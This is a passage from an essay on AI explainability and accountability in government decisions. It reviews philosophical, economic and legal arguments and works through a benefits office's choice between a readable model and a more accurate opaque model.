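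*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that the kind of explanation Rudin criticises, even when approximate, can help clinicians understand a system, justify their decisions and make fewer mistakes together with the AI. This may be true for some teams of doctors, but explanations rarely helped people catch errors in the experiments on human review, which gives little reason to expect the same benefits for officials who decide benefits claims.

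Kate Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation*, starts with the person affected by a decision. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge or the rules, so he has no way to knowingly follow the rules or contest the charge. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and holding decision-makers to account for their mistakes.

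Vredenburgh argues that an interest becomes a right if it is weighty and under threat, if the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and if nobody affected could reasonably reject the burden the right imposes. Self-advocacy is especially weighty where people cannot avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a benefits office. The right would entitle people to know the rules behind a decision, what caused the outcome under those rules, and what justifies it, with free help from experts. It would not require disclosing the model's weights to them.

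Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Elanor Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends evaluating the systems' outcomes as a better way to get the same benefits.

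Taylor's proposal would serve some of the interests that Vredenburgh describes. If an agency publishes its error rates for each group, voters can demand better rules. But learning that the model is right 94% of the time doesn't help an applicant whose rent the office recorded wrongly. They need to know that the rent affected the decision. Taylor's doubt about feasibility also applies less to the benefits model than to a large neural network, because the office can rerun the model with a different rent and report the result.

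Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, holds that a public agency owes an explanation to the whole political community, regardless of what it also owes the applicant. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, which public agencies now do partly through AI. Even when an agency's aims are good, its power is permissible only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it is using that power legitimately and with proper authority. According to a summary in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), agencies would have to show that their training data are appropriate evidence, that their decision-making is robust, and that their systems can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

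On this view, 40,000 accurate letters to applicants would be insufficient if nobody outside the office could tell what the model was doing overall. The public could also have a good account of the system while some applicants received poor letters. Lazar and Vredenburgh therefore ask an auditor to check different documents.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is more willing to compromise. Abiri defines legitimacy as people's belief that power is rightfully exercised, and argues that good performance alone does not produce it. Social media, for example, widened access to speech but still provoked a public revolt over who set the rules. If an agency cannot explain each decision, though, Abiri would accept published principles on what the system will and won't do, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed. These substitutes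 could win acceptance for a system that does not deserve it, so an auditor still has to test whether the model follows the published principles.

### When banning complex models is wasteful

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) treat this as an economic question in *Unpacking the Black Box*. A regulator oversees a lender that builds a credit-scoring model and has different interests from the regulator. The regulator can understand only a short description of the model, based on a few variables. It can either permit only models simple enough to understand completely, or allow complex ones and set rules for what the short description must look like.

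A simplified case shows the trade-off. Let *f*ₚ be the scoring function the regulator would choose and *f*ₐ the one the lender would choose. Suppose the regulator's loss is the squared distance between *f*ₚ and the function in use. Let *r*(*g*) be the size of the part of any function *g* that a short description misses.

If the regulator bans complex models, it can force the lender to use the simple part of *f*ₚ and loses only what simple models cannot express, *r*(*f*ₚ)². If it allows complex models, it can bring the described part into line, but the lender gets its way in the part that the description misses, at a cost of *r*(*f*ₐ − *f*ₚ)². The ban is better only when

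*r*(*f*ₚ) < *r*(*f*ₐ − *f*ₚ),

that is, when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than its disagreement with the lender. If simple models miss a part of size 3 and the hidden disagreement has size 1, the ban costs 9 and the alternative costs 1.

The regulator can reduce the second drawback by choosing a better description of the model. Most explanation tools summarise what drives a model's scores on average. Blattner and colleagues show that asking about the features most closely connected with the conflict of interest generally works better. If the lender would distort the model in only one way, one well-chosen figure can be enough to prevent it.

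In a test on credit records, a lender's model was trained on more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 features. Without regulation, the model was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced this gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. A complex model with a general-purpose description reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and one with a description aimed at the disparity brought the gap close to zero while still predicting risk well.

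The benefits auditor can use the same idea. If the city pays the supplier for each overpayment that investigators find, the supplier profits from a model that flags too many people. The auditor should then ask what pushed scores above 0.80 in the files where investigators found no overpayment, rather than request a list of the features that matter most on average.

An earlier version of the paper also concludes that regulating by results alone is generally not the best policy. Results depend partly on luck. If a regulator punishes every lender whose losses are high, an honest lender may turn away all risky borrowers in case a recession comes. A benefits supplier that loses its contract whenever the gap between groups exceeds three points has a similar incentive to stop flagging some applicants whose files justify a flag.

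This result is significant because the economists value explanations only as a means to better outcomes, yet still find that a regulator should look inside the model. The method's weakness is that someone has to identify the conflict of interest beforehand. A supplier whose model is distorted for a reason nobody suspected could pass a well-targeted audit. The calculation also leaves out the applicant's claim to an explanation, which might justify a readable model even where a ban is economically wasteful.

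### Should courts defer to audits?

Caputo traces the conflict between ability and oversight back to 1887, when the US Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Government needs expertise to deal with a new technology, but expertise makes its decisions harder for judges, legislators and voters to follow. During a case about pollution rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo calls this conflict the *capability-accountability trap*.

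American law responded by requiring agencies to keep records and state reasons, and the requirements accumulated. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air changed one number and took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and the preamble, which was meant to be concise, was 200 pages long. Caputo thinks much of this paperwork shows what experts say they did rather than what they did, because nobody can inspect their thinking.

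Caputo's solution is for courts to defer to audits of AI systems. Making agencies justify AI outputs in ordinary legal prose would reward them for telling a good story about the system without establishing that it works. Caputo still wants agencies to send people individual explanations, and would check the factors those explanations cite against how the system behaves in similar cases.

Such a scheme needs auditors whom a court can trust. An agency's own audit unit knows the system best but may share its developers' blind spots. Government auditors such as the Government Accountability Office are more independent but would need more technical staff. Caputo would add a central body to review the systems with the greatest impact. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact, so this body could concentrate on about one in eight.

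A court should defer on whether a model does its task well, but decide for itself whether the agency was allowed to set that task. Even if an auditor had found that ChatGPT identified grants related to diversity very accurately, the terminations of the humanities grants would have been just as unconstitutional, because the fault was in the question the staff asked. Caputo warns that officials can use AI to disguise political choices as technical ones, and would require agencies to state the value judgements built into a system.

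It is less clear whether deferring to auditors would satisfy Lazar, because the public would be trusting courts, which would be trusting auditors, who would be trusting their tests. If the auditors publish their methods and enough of their evidence for other experts to challenge, competent citizens can arguably judge the system through them, but not if the supplier keeps most of the evidence secret.

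### What people choose

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put the choice to two citizens' juries in England. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days hearing experts and discussing the issues. They then voted on which of three systems to use in each of four situations. One system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, another matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the last was better than the expert and explained nothing.

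| Situation | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in medicine but were much more reluctant to give up explanations elsewhere. They valued explanations partly because they help people improve their prospects and help staff find and correct bias. An explanation matters less to a stroke patient, who mainly needs the right treatment, than to a rejected job applicant, who can act on the reason.

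The kidney vote is awkward for Rueda and colleagues, because almost all the jurors gave up explanations in the kind of decision where those philosophers consider them indispensable. One group remarked, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." That is the winner's point of view, and a patient whom the system passed over might feel differently. In their comments on the scenario, the jurors said more about successful transplants than about the people still waiting.

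None of the situations was about benefits. A benefits decision seems closer to the hiring and criminal justice cases, since an applicant can often act on the reason for a refusal, but 36 people's votes on other subjects are weak evidence for that. The juries also disagreed about hiring, with 14 of 18 jurors in Coventry choosing the middle system and those in Manchester splitting evenly between the three. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the votes do not show how much accuracy people would give up in a real system.

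Survey results are also mixed. In seven studies published in 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that people cared more about being able to interpret AI when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but in those same conditions they put accuracy first if they could not have both. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people to judge companies' algorithmic decisions. A good outcome made a decision seem more legitimate, and offering an appeal helped when the outcome was bad, but neither made up for using an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race.

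Some of the demand for explanations may rest on a mistake. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a study by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms than about human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This supports Zerilli's diagnosis, but it doesn't follow that people should worry less about machines, since they might instead worry more about officials.

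### The benefits office's choice

Suppose the benefits office is choosing between two new models to decide all 40,000 applications outright. The one with readable reasoning is wrong more often than the other, but people can see why it refused them, so more of them appeal successfully.

| | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 3,600 (9%) | 2,400 (6%) |
| Corrected on appeal | 1,440 (40% of errors) | 240 (10% of errors) |
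| Still wrong | 2,160 | 2,160 |

With *N* applications, an error rate *e* and a share *c* of errors corrected, *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors remain. Comparing error rates alone would have favoured the opaque model, which gives 1,200 fewer people a wrong decision, but appeals remove that entire advantage.

But the two models are not yet equal, because appeals take time. Suppose every error is a refusal of someone who qualifies, that person loses 12 months of benefits if the refusal is not corrected, and a successful appeal takes four months. Applicants then lose or wait for a total of 31,680 months of benefits under the readable model and 26,880 under the opaque one. If the office can decide appeals in two weeks, the difference shrinks from 4,800 months to about 600.

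The office can also learn from appeals. If it finds from the 1,440 successful ones that a single badly chosen rule caused 600 of the errors, fixing that rule would reduce the readable model's errors to 3,000. If appeals still correct 40% of these, 1,800 will remain, and the total will fall to 26,400 months, which is below the opaque model's total even if appeals take four months. The 240 successful appeals against the opaque model would give the office less to learn from, and staff could not simply look up the rule at fault.

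The supplier of the opaque model could rerun it for each refused applicant and report a change that would have reversed the result. If that raised the share of errors corrected from 10% to 25%, the opaque model would also leave 1,800 errors uncorrected. The city should therefore ask both suppliers to show, in a trial with real appeals, what share of errors people manage to correct.

Appeals can have a high success rate and still correct few errors. If only 100 people appeal and 40 win, the success rate is 40%, but the office has corrected only about 1% of its 3,600 errors. To measure the share of errors that appeals correct, the auditor needs caseworkers to decide a random sample of applications again, including those where nobody appealed. People rarely appeal mistakes in their favour, so if half the errors are overpayments, even a perfect appeals system will leave about half of all errors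 in place.

On the original figures, the readable model is the better choice if appeals are quick, because it also gives a checkable reason to the 36,400 people whose decisions were right. If appeals take many months and the office cannot speed them up, the extra 1,200 people whose decisions the model initially gets wrong are a strong reason against using it. Vredenburgh's test of tolerable cost applies here, because the explanations would have to be justifiable to those people too.

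### When the reason is part of the decision

This calculation depends on the office being able to tell a wrong decision from a right one without knowing why the model made it. Often it can. Doctors can see whether a transplanted kidney works even if nobody can explain the match, and a caseworker with a claimant's payslips can check whether their income meets the legal limit.

Results can stand in for reasons in such cases if the evidence of success is independent of the model, covers the people it turned down, and measures what the public cares about. The evidence must also come from current cases, as Amsterdam found when its model passed tests on old data but failed in a pilot. When a model chooses whom to investigate, its results meet these conditions only if the office also checks a random sample of the people the model did not flag.

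Other decisions cannot be judged right or wrong without knowing the reason for them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses doctors who withdraw treatment, which they may do because it cannot help the patient or because someone else needs the bed. The patient, the prognosis and the act could be identical in both cases, but the family would have different grounds for objecting. Lack of openness about which reason applies is a major cause of disputes, and more accurate survival predictions would not settle them.

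Many government decisions can be wrong because of the reasons behind them, even when their results are good. An agency may cancel a grant because its budget has run out, but not because it dislikes the recipient's opinions. An official who investigates someone for having a foreign surname has acted wrongly even if the investigation uncovers an unreported job. Error rates cannot reveal these wrongs, because a lawful decision could have led to the same outcome.

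An office may need different evidence for different decisions based on the same risk score. If the risk model is accurate and its inputs are lawful, good results largely justify asking an applicant for payslips. If the office later uses the score to accuse the applicant of fraud, it also needs evidence of what the applicant knew and meant to do, because fraud requires intent. It needs this evidence no matter how often its earlier accusations proved correct.
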